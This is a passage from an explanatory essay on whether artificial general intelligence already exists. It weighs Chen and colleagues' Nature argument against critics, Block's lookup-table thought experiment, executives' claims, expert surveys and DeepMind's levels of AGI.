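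Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also give four reasons why people are reluctant to accept that AGI exists: distrust of the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and fear of the economic consequences. These might explain why some people disagree, but they aren't evidence that those people are wrong. The essay also responds to critics who say that an AGI must work in a particular way, for instance by manipulating symbols according to logical rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing a good test should be enough. If a system can pass the test without being intelligent, they would change the test instead of adding a rule about how developers must build the system.

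### Comparing an LLM with one person

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing threshold is unnecessary. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They discussed the question for about a year before publishing the paper as an invited opinion article in *Nature* that February.

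Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes proponents who start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They say such a system needs enough breadth (abilities in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in those areas). To settle what counts as "enough", they look at clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They accept that any exact boundary would be arbitrary, but argue that clear cases can be recognised without one, just as we can know the Amazon is a forest without knowing how many trees make a forest.

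Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, sets out four things that Chen and colleagues think general intelligence does not require:

- It doesn't require perfection. Few people know everything even about their own specialism.
- It doesn't require universality. No one person can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't.
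- It doesn't require human likeness. The human brain is only one way of producing intelligence, and others may work very differently.
- It doesn't require superintelligence, or abilities beyond those of any human.

These four points rule out some common objections. A critic who says that an AGI must make revolutionary discoveries, for example, would have to deny general intelligence to nearly everyone who has ever lived. On this view, Hendrycks and colleagues' pass mark is also too high.

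However, the point that nobody can do everything only excuses a system for lacking abilities that many people also lack. An AGI might not need to prove theorems, for example, because most people can't. The same point is a poor defence of GPT-5, which scored zero for the kind of memory that lets nearly every adult remember tomorrow what a colleague explained today.

Chen and colleagues don't rely on any single test. They sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the one before.

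| Tier | What a system has to do | Their view of current LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert level | Win gold medals at olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Met |
| Superhuman level | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not necessary, since few humans do |

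Chen and colleagues think that LLMs have already provided more evidence of general intelligence than anyone asks of a human being. Their reason is that people assume a stranger is generally intelligent after a ten-minute conversation, even though most people never take a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation, and hardly anyone has an olympiad medal.

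The expert tier combines abilities supported by very different evidence. Olympiads have fixed problems and official marking schemes, so it's fairly clear what a gold medal means. Practical reasoning, like noticing that a plan has stopped making sense or deciding which of two angry customers to call back first, has no similar problems or marking schemes. An LLM could excel at mathematics and still be much less reliable at practical reasoning.

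### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It doesn't require perfection, universality, human likeness or superintelligence.
3. People judge whether someone else has general intelligence from what that person says and does. They are right to, because general intelligence is the best explanation of such performance.
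4. The same performance is equally good evidence of general intelligence in a machine.
5. Current LLMs perform at least as well as many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent.
6. Therefore, current LLMs have general intelligence.

Premise 3 relies on what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. If a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella, it is reasonable to believe that it is raining, because rain is the best explanation. Likewise, nobody can directly observe another person's understanding, but intelligence explains a sensible conversation better than luck does.

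Few critics dispute premise 1, though some psychologists do. Alison Gopnik, for example, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines. Chen and colleagues set that view aside because it has little to do with most discussion of AI. Feser objects that premise 2 is circular because "cognitive" tasks are usually just the ones that take intelligence. The circularity doesn't seem very harmful, because Chen and colleagues also list the areas they have in mind, and a tester could use that list without the word "cognitive".

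The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A person who wins a gold medal for mathematics can almost certainly also remember last week, learn a card game from a friend, and find the way to the kitchen. These abilities go together in people, so a little evidence supports a broad conclusion about a person, but there's no guarantee that they go together in an LLM.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who defend the view, concede that someone who passes a medical or law exam usually has many related skills, whereas the LLMs of 2023 could pass those exams without being fit to practise. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine's score on a human exam doesn't show that it can do what a person with the same score can do. Asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person needn't be prejudice, because people already know much more about what other people are like than about LLMs.

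Other critics dispute premise 4 because of how LLMs work. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour, since an enormous table of prepared answers could produce the right output without any intelligence. In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) claims that the known process by which LLMs generate text already explains what they do.

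A defender could avoid much of this by testing LLMs directly on a very wide range of tasks. If general intelligence is just the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks, then success at those tasks doesn't have to be explained by a hidden property. This version of the argument doesn't need premise 4, but it requires far more evidence than olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, because "almost all" cognitive tasks include many ordinary ones.

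### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues reject some critics' claim that general intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also note that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, which did not reduce his intelligence. They conclude that the ability to move is separate from general intelligence, and that the objection is biased towards humans.

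Hawking's case doesn't show that a system could acquire general intelligence without ever having had a body. He grew up able to walk, talk and handle objects, and he still had a living body after he lost those abilities. His case shows only that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement. The same objection applies to the brain in a vat if it was once in someone's body.

The alien is a better example, because it doesn't depend on the alien having a body like ours. But it already assumes that the alien is intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the real concern is whether a system can get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which an alien that survived long enough to build a radio presumably could. He also denies that the objection is biased towards humans, since many of the people who raise it would call some molluscs intelligent.

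Daniel Story, another commenter, finds it odd that Chen and colleagues complain about human bias when their own definition is based on what humans can do. If controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, a system with no body fails part of the definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that it doesn't count, which is consistent with most recent definitions, though partly because researchers changed them. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Mitchell recounts that researchers later narrowed AGI to "cognitive tasks", after folding laundry proved harder for machines than chess.

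The lack of a body might still show up in tasks that an LLM does on a screen. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) described a test in which LLMs had to draw a possum and label five body parts. They drew the animal well but put the labels in nearly random places, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blamed their lack of experience with the physical world. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought it was probably an engineering problem that developers would fix within one to three years. If so, a system could learn what it needs to know about bodies without having one.

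Chen and colleagues' reply therefore successfully rebuts the claim that a body is strictly necessary, for which their critics offer little evidence. But it doesn't show that current LLMs understand the physical world as well as most people do.

### Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

Another objection is that LLMs don't want anything. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to assign a task. But they argue that intelligence requires neither independent goals nor initiative, and compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues think greater autonomy makes it more urgent to govern AI systems but doesn't make the systems more intelligent.

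Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, found this reply far too hasty. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals when the situation changes, and adapt as it pursues them. If he is right, an oracle that only answers questions isn't generally intelligent, however accurate it is.

Having initiative is different from being able to work out what a task requires. Suppose an office assistant never suggests a project but, when told to organise a conference, finds out that the venue has flooded and books another. The assistant has no initiative but can form new goals within the task. Few people would doubt the assistant's intelligence, though they might if the assistant kept sending out directions to the flooded venue.

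The comparison with an oracle works well for initiative. It also works better for goals within a task than Conner allows, because a developer can put an oracle in a loop, as developers do with LLMs to make agents. An oracle that always answered correctly would then run the conference well.

The example of the Oracle of Delphi shows that a system without goals of its own could be generally intelligent, so the objection that LLMs lack such goals fails in principle. However, the imagined oracle is always right, while LLMs make mistakes. When an LLM is run in a loop, one bad answer can spoil every step after it. Whether current LLMs choose sensible steps over a long task is a factual question that the example can't settle.

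The reply also doesn't work for every definition. OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system that only answers questions can't be an AGI in that sense, even if its answers are perfect.

### Mistakes and slow learning

Chen and colleagues answer two other objections similarly, by pointing to the same faults in people. LLMs state false things confidently, but humans also have false memories and biases, and nobody concludes that humans lack intelligence. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky, and those answers probably do contain more of the errors. The commenter thinks an LLM's errors are less predictable, which would make them more serious than a person's even if they were no more frequent.

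LLMs also need far more examples than a child does to learn a concept. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both took up a new game, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so anyone who accepts his definition will reject the reply.

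### "General intelligence" and "AGI"

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short response to the *Nature* article, objects to its wording. Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have general intelligence, then switch to calling them AGI. The two claims are almost the same literally, since an LLM is artificial. But "AGI" has come to suggest something like Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and many people use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Readers may therefore think the article claims more than its evidence supports.

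The title's phrase "human-level intelligence" raises a similar problem. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a system could have it in one sense but not in another. The *Nature* article gives strong evidence that LLMs are widely general and excel at some difficult tasks. To show that they are human-level across most cognitive tasks, Chen and colleagues would also need evidence about the easy things people do all day.

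### Claims by company heads

Chen and colleagues work at universities. Other claims that AGI has arrived come from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on, and who offer much less argument.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in September 2023 that "AGI has been achieved internally". According to Marcus, Altman may have been joking, and he took it back within hours. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived. By December 2025 he was saying that AGI had, in some sense, already arrived.

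A claim that AGI arrived at no particular time is very hard to check, though Altman may be right that progress is gradual. The claim also fits poorly with the charter of his company, OpenAI, which sets a threshold that a system either has or hasn't crossed.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in March 2026 that AGI had been reached. He seems to have meant an AI that could build a billion-dollar business. A commenter on Find Way's personal blog post *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) objected that nobody had tried this yet. The only large experiments the commenter knew of had put AI in charge of virtual vending machines and hot-dog stands.

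Even a successful trial wouldn't show much about general intelligence. The standard is too high because almost no human could build a billion-dollar business, but it may also be too low because a company can make a fortune from one lucky product or a very good trading program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already criticised a smaller version of the test, proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI would try to turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. They called it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist". When Huang repeated his claim in September 2026, Marcus complained that Huang gave no definition.

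Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, raised the subject again at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's claim that AGI may have arrived, or be close, is much weaker than the claim in *Nature*, because it would still be true if Astra were not an AGI but a later model were. A launch announcement also could not show that Astra met the charter's definition, because hardly anyone outside the company had yet used it for paid work, let alone for most kinds of it. Astra's results on independent tests are better evidence than OpenAI's statements at the launch.

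Nvidia sells more chips if its customers believe that AI can do almost any job. OpenAI sells access to its models, and its agreement with Microsoft gives the word "AGI" legal consequences. These interests are a good reason to give the statements little weight without separate evidence, though they don't make the statements false.

Chen and colleagues think that commercial interests also push people towards denying that AGI exists. According to Johnson, they believe industry leaders often judge AI by whether it is profitable, and so demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which those leaders would never expect of a person. A company that wants to replace its accounts department has much more reason to care whether an LLM makes mistakes than whether it is generally intelligent.

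## The view that no AGI exists

People who deny that AGI exists rely on two different arguments. One is that performance is the wrong kind of evidence, because a system could give intelligent answers without being intelligent. The other is that current systems don't perform well enough, because they lack abilities that an AGI would need, such as learning on the job. A model that learned on the job would partly answer the second argument, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that everything an LLM produces is imitation.

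### Right answers from the wrong process

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand a short reply to Chen and colleagues that *Nature* published in 2026. They think Chen and colleagues have confused intelligence with "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" of it. Their main point, which comes from psychology, is that two creatures can behave the same way for very different reasons.

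Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. A child might get the same score, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that the pigeons' success doesn't show that they could reason abstractly or use what they had learned anywhere else.

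That is a good reason to distrust a single test, but a weaker reason to distrust performance in general, because a second task, such as drawing a person, would distinguish the child from the pigeon. Chen and colleagues rely on a wide range of tasks, and no pigeon comes close to matching people across them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that developers train models on benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A doctor who diagnosed patients equally well with and without their test results would also raise suspicion. But the researchers found this fault by changing the test and observing how the models performed, so it doesn't show that performance is the wrong thing to look at.

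The reply also accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and cites Legg and Hutter for the original standard. Legg and Hutter's formula favours breadth, but it doesn't account for how an agent earns its rewards, so it doesn't support the demand for the right kind of process.

### A study of how people and LLMs judge news sites

The main experimental evidence that LLMs judge differently from people comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, by Loru, Nudo, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025). The researchers first gave six LLMs the text of 2,286 English-language news home pages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against published standards.

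The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models may have treated ordinary conservative journalism as suspect because it shares some of that vocabulary.

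The team then gave the models only the web address of each site. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. So most of the models' success didn't depend on reading the page.

In the second part of the study, 50 Italian speakers with no special expertise followed the same procedure as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

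1. Choose five of six criteria for judging a news site, and rank them.
2. Read the home page and up to two articles.
3. Assess the site on the chosen criteria.
4. Decide whether the site is reliable.

People and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, while people often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

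Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a case where LLMs often reached the same verdicts as people, but in different ways. The direct comparison doesn't fit that description well. It covered only 27 sites, and the agents rejected 77% of those that the human participants considered reliable. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. The models' verdicts resembled those of the experts, but the researchers compared the models' criteria with those of the non-experts. Loru and colleagues themselves report that the agents were closer than the participants to professional fact-checkers in the priority they gave to ownership.

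Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, whereas LLMs stayed confident. That would be an important difference, but the published paper's main results compare verdicts and criteria, not confidence.

Judging a site by its name may not be unique to machines either, since someone who trusts a newspaper they have read for years is doing much the same. Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* lists an outlet's track record among the things people consider when they see a doubtful headline.

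The article in Scientific American also claims more than the study can support when it says LLMs match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Loru and colleagues concluded only that the models "may rely" on associations between words. They inferred this from the keywords and criteria the models gave, which they call indirect evidence, and didn't examine the models' internal workings. The models were also older and weaker than the ones Chen and colleagues were writing about. The study gives decent evidence that some LLMs weighed criteria differently from some people, but very little evidence about whether either way of weighing them counts as intelligent.

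### Whether knowing how a machine works rules out intelligence

Vannacci makes the mechanism objection without any experiment. In his view, Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as black boxes to be compared by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci would accept that a system was an AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

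It's hard to see how any machine could meet that requirement, because a computer program's behaviour always follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained every human decision in terms of brain cells, Vannacci's test would also seem to remove the grounds for calling anyone intelligent. He could reply that humans are exempt because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but the test would then apply only to machines.

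"It predicts the next word" also explains little, because it describes what developers trained the system to do without explaining how the system does it. A model that has to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story might guess a common surname or keep track of the clues. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers "lack a detailed account" of how LLMs' abilities emerged. Vannacci concedes that the internal steps are hard to trace but doesn't think this makes LLMs mysterious.

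Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the comments on Daily Nous. A shopper can identify real fruit at a glance, because shops sell real fruit. If the shopper learns that a nearby factory has spent years perfecting wax apples, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, he says, people should be slower to infer intelligence from human-sounding text when they know that engineers built the system to produce it. He would trust the inference more with an alien, because an alien would presumably have evolved.

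This justifies asking for more evidence, as a sensible shopper would by cutting the apple open. But Maudlin thinks no amount of good output would be enough by itself, and he relies on a famous thought experiment to support this claim.

### A machine with every answer stored in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Before attacking the behavioural standard used in the Turing test, he made it stricter, because the test relies on a human judge and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, a 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Under Block's stricter definition, which has no judge, a system has conversational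 intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

He then described a machine that meets the definition without any intelligence. It works like this:

1. Programmers set a time limit for the conversation, such as one hour. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into it.
2. They write down every possible conversation in which the machine's side makes sense.
3. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line.
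4. When the person replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far, and prints the line after that.

Block's machine could discuss a bereavement or a chess opening perfectly well, but it doesn't work anything out, because its programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations. If Block is right, no amount of sensible conversation can guarantee intelligence.

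Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation in a table. If a person chose among only 10,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An LLM fits on a few computers, so it can't store such a table and must produce most of its answers by some more general method.

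Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant. Once the table has shown that an unintelligent system could behave intelligently, he says, the only remaining question is how small such a system can be, and LLMs show that it can be smaller than the universe. But that step assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he set out to prove. The table shows that perfect output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but not that LLMs resemble the table in the relevant respect.

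Block warned against one misuse of his argument. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He wrote that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". So besides showing that LLMs work differently from people, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to show that the difference is more like that between a person and the lookup table than that between a person and a Martian, which the news study can't do.

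The table matters more under some definitions of AGI than others. Chen and colleagues start from the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks, and a large enough table could do any of those that take place through a keyboard. A table of the right actions could also score well on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's definition excludes the table because all the table's knowledge is built in and it learns nothing. But to apply his definition, a tester has to know what the builders put into the machine as well as observe what it does.

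### Whether LLMs have a model of the world

Critics often say that LLMs match patterns in text and have no inner model of the world. Chen and colleagues, as quoted on Daily Nous, reply that a system has a world model as long as it can work out how things would turn out under different conditions. Someone who knows that a glass would break if it fell on tiles but might survive landing on carpet has a small model of glasses and floors. LLMs can answer many questions of this kind.

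Ali Hasan, a commenter, objects that this reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside think he understands the language. If Searle's argument is right, an LLM's good answers about falling glasses don't prove that it understands what it is saying.

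The two sides agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. Quattrociocchi, writing in Scientific American, accepts that an LLM can reproduce "if-then" reasoning about moral dilemmas fairly well, but denies that it imagines anything while doing so. Asking LLMs more questions won't settle whether they imagine anything, but evidence from inside the models might.

Some of this evidence exists. A commenter on Leiter Reports points to "induction heads", small circuits in an LLM that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If a story introduces a character called Dorvan Plisk and later mentions "Dorvan", such a circuit predicts "Plisk", even if that name never appeared in training. This simple rule works on new material, so it is hard to call it a memory of old text. The same commenter cites research both for and against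 the idea that LLMs form systematic world models. Findings like these count against Vannacci's claim that next-word prediction is explanation enough, but a few circuits come nowhere near explaining general intelligence.

As Johnson describes the related "stochastic parrot" objection, LLMs must fail at truly new problems if they merely recombine patterns from their training data. Olympiad organisers set new problems every year, so the gold-medal results that Chen and colleagues cite count against the strong form of this objection. Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise a similar objection about the open mathematical problems that LLMs had solved by early 2026, saying that the models mostly searched and recombined known techniques. They may be right, but many human mathematicians do the same for most of their careers.

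Some critics put the objection in terms of interpolation, which means filling gaps between known cases, and extrapolation, which means going beyond them. Predicting the price of a 150-square-metre house from the prices of 100- and 200-square-metre houses is interpolation, while predicting the price of a 2,000-square-metre palace from them is extrapolation. One commenter on Leiter Reports thinks LLMs can only interpolate, but adds that most human work, including most science, is also interpolation. The commenter who mentioned induction heads doubts that the distinction is useful here. Most new houses fall among the old ones when each is described by two or three measurements, but with thousands of measurements almost every new house lies outside them in some respect. Almost everything an LLM does with new text would therefore count as extrapolation.

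Chen and colleagues therefore have a good reply to the claim that LLMs only repeat what they have read, but they have not shown that answering questions about a world is the same as understanding it. Nor have their critics said what a machine would have to contain for them to accept that it understands.

### The abilities that critics say are missing

The second argument avoids most of this, because even someone who thinks only performance counts can judge that LLMs don't perform well enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that LLMs lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, change their answers when users reword a prompt, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. Other critics add that LLMs can't retain what they learn while working or cope with the physical world.

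**Lasting learning** matters most to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared AI agents with an employee or intern and said that they couldn't yet do the job, partly because nobody can tell them something and expect them to remember it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said at the All-In Summit in September 2025 that AI still lacked continual learning. By his standard, an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that people have, and he objected to the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" for models that could still get simple mathematics wrong.

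**Reliability** is the second half of Hassabis's complaint, and it is central for Marcus. An assistant that can get a hard calculation right and an easy one wrong needs supervision on both, because the supervisor can't tell in advance which one will go wrong. Marcus introduces the longer reply to Chen and colleagues by contrasting benchmark scores with "real world flexibility", which he considers the historical core of AGI. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that he disputed the claim that Astra was an AGI.

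Another commenter on Leiter Reports argues that a general intelligence needs **goals of its own**. In a truly unfamiliar situation, nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. On this view, a system that waits for instructions is a versatile tool, and the general intelligence belongs to its user. This objection is stronger than the complaint that LLMs lack initiative, because it ties goals to generality.

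A reply on the same page cites evidence that LLMs plan ahead before they write, and that reasoning models set themselves smaller goals, keep track of them and backtrack from dead ends. Its author suspects that LLMs lack independent goals largely because companies don't want to sell products with unpredictable aims, and mentions experimental agents that do generate their own goals. That would explain why other systems lack independent goals, but they would still lack them.

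Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, puts the most weight on **physical competence**. He told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. LeCun has long argued that text contains too little information about how the world behaves, and that machines should learn to predict the consequences of actions from richer data such as video. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence itself specialised, so his claim is about human-level AI and does not rule out a more limited kind of AGI.

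Quattrociocchi makes a similar point in Scientific American by imagining a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor might sound perfect, yet most patients would want someone else. On his blog, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, and judges often leave out their real reasons. A commenter replies that this would make LLMs ignorant, not unintelligent. A human who had learned the law only from books would probably make the same mistake.

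Critics often say that AGI has always implied these abilities. The four main definitions give them only partial support.

| Ability | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | Forgetting useful facts costs reward | Not in the basic version | Not mentioned, though many jobs need it | 10 of 100 points |
| Reliability | Errors cost reward | Errors lower the measured skill | Implied by "outperform humans" | Includes 4 points for not inventing facts |
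| Goals of its own | Not required, since the environment supplies the reward | Not required, since the task supplies the score | Requires high autonomy, which need not mean independent goals | Not required |
| Physical competence | No special requirement | No special requirement | Required, on a plain reading | Excluded |

Of the requirements for AGI that current systems are said to lack, lasting learning and reliability have the widest support, and a user would notice their absence first. LLMs' lack of bodies or ambitions rules out AGI only under a definition that requires them. Karpathy's definition includes physical work. He told Patel that he still uses OpenAI's early idea of a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and that leaving out physical work is a major concession.

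### What surveys of experts show

No large survey described here asked experts directly whether an AGI already exists. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a closely related question in a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. It asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and about 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

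People who thought an AGI already existed would hardly have given that answer, so the result suggests that most respondents thought none did. The survey is limited as evidence about October 2026 because respondents were judging the models of early 2025 and may have disagreed about what "current approaches" covered. A researcher who expected progress from new training methods could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within a few years.

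The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined an AGI as a system that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 2047.

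Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A forecast of 2050 implies only that the forecaster probably doesn't think AGI, in the sense the question used, exists today. No human could meet the institute's standard, since nobody outperforms nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers at their own jobs. Chen and colleagues require only what they would require of an ordinary person, so one of them could answer "2050" to the institute's question and consistently believe that AGI is already here.

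## The view that a limited AGI has existed

On this view, a system that can attempt almost any cognitive task but does many of them poorly is a limited AGI. Someone can therefore accept most criticisms of LLMs and still think that an AGI has existed. Unlike Chen and colleagues, people who hold this view don't have to show that LLMs match an ordinary adult, but they have to say how weak or narrow a system can be and still count as an AGI.

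### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to argue that a limited AGI has existed. Their scale has six levels of performance, and a system at any level can be narrow or general.

| Level | Performance on most of its tasks | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
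| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a program from about 1970 that moved imaginary blocks on command | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | Not yet achieved |
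| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For a test of written English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. The Emerging level compares the system with someone who lacks the skill, which makes it easy to reach on some tasks and hard on others. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't translate it at all, so even a clumsy translation is better. But almost everyone can remember what a friend said yesterday, so a system needs a decent memory to match even an unskilled person.

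Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so the same system can be general at one level and not at another. Suppose a chatbot tries 100 kinds of task. It matches an unskilled human on 95 of them, the median skilled adult on 60, and the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 20. It is clearly general at the Emerging level but not at the Expert level. It is hard to say whether it is a Competent AGI, because 60 of 100 meets the definition's requirement of "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues also expect the eventual threshold to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100.

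The paper doesn't set that percentage or list the tasks. Aguilera Briones gives the scale only partial credit for testability because the paper describes what a future benchmark would need but doesn't supply one. He also sees an advantage in having several levels instead of a single yes-or-no threshold, because they make it harder to raise the standard after a system meets it.

The paper contains two rules that can conflict. Under the first, a system reaches a level if it passes the great majority of tasks at that level. Under the second, a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. ChatGPT in September 2023 could not remember a conversation from the day before, which nearly everyone can do. That failure ruled it out as even an Emerging AGI under the counterexample rule, but not under the majority rule.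 Morris and colleagues evidently applied the majority rule when they filled in the table.

The levels explain why people who disagree about AGI often misunderstand each other. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level and OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level, three steps higher. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could therefore be right that AGI in their sense existed in 2023, and OpenAI could also be right that it had not yet built AGI in its own sense. Morris and colleagues, however, think range alone is not enough. They say that an LLM that can attempt mathematics and programming but is not reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough across its range of tasks.

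### What DeepMind has said since

A 2025 revision of the paper renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional" and still marked Competent AGI as not yet achieved. Three DeepMind papers from 2026 discuss the subject again, but none places a named model on the scale.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026) argues that a system's level depends on its floor, the baseline of ability above which its strengths rise. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average human entrant in a mathematics competition, but about one standard deviation below the average person on Chollet's grid puzzles, which would put it behind roughly 84% of people. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved slightly at mathematics and rose above the human average on the puzzles, so the floor rose much faster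 than the peak. The team uses these two tests only to illustrate the method, and they aren't enough to place a model on the scale.

A strict reading of "floor" weakens the limited view. If every ability must meet the floor, a system that retains nothing between conversations would not reach even the Emerging level, however well it writes, because its memory is worse than an unskilled human's.

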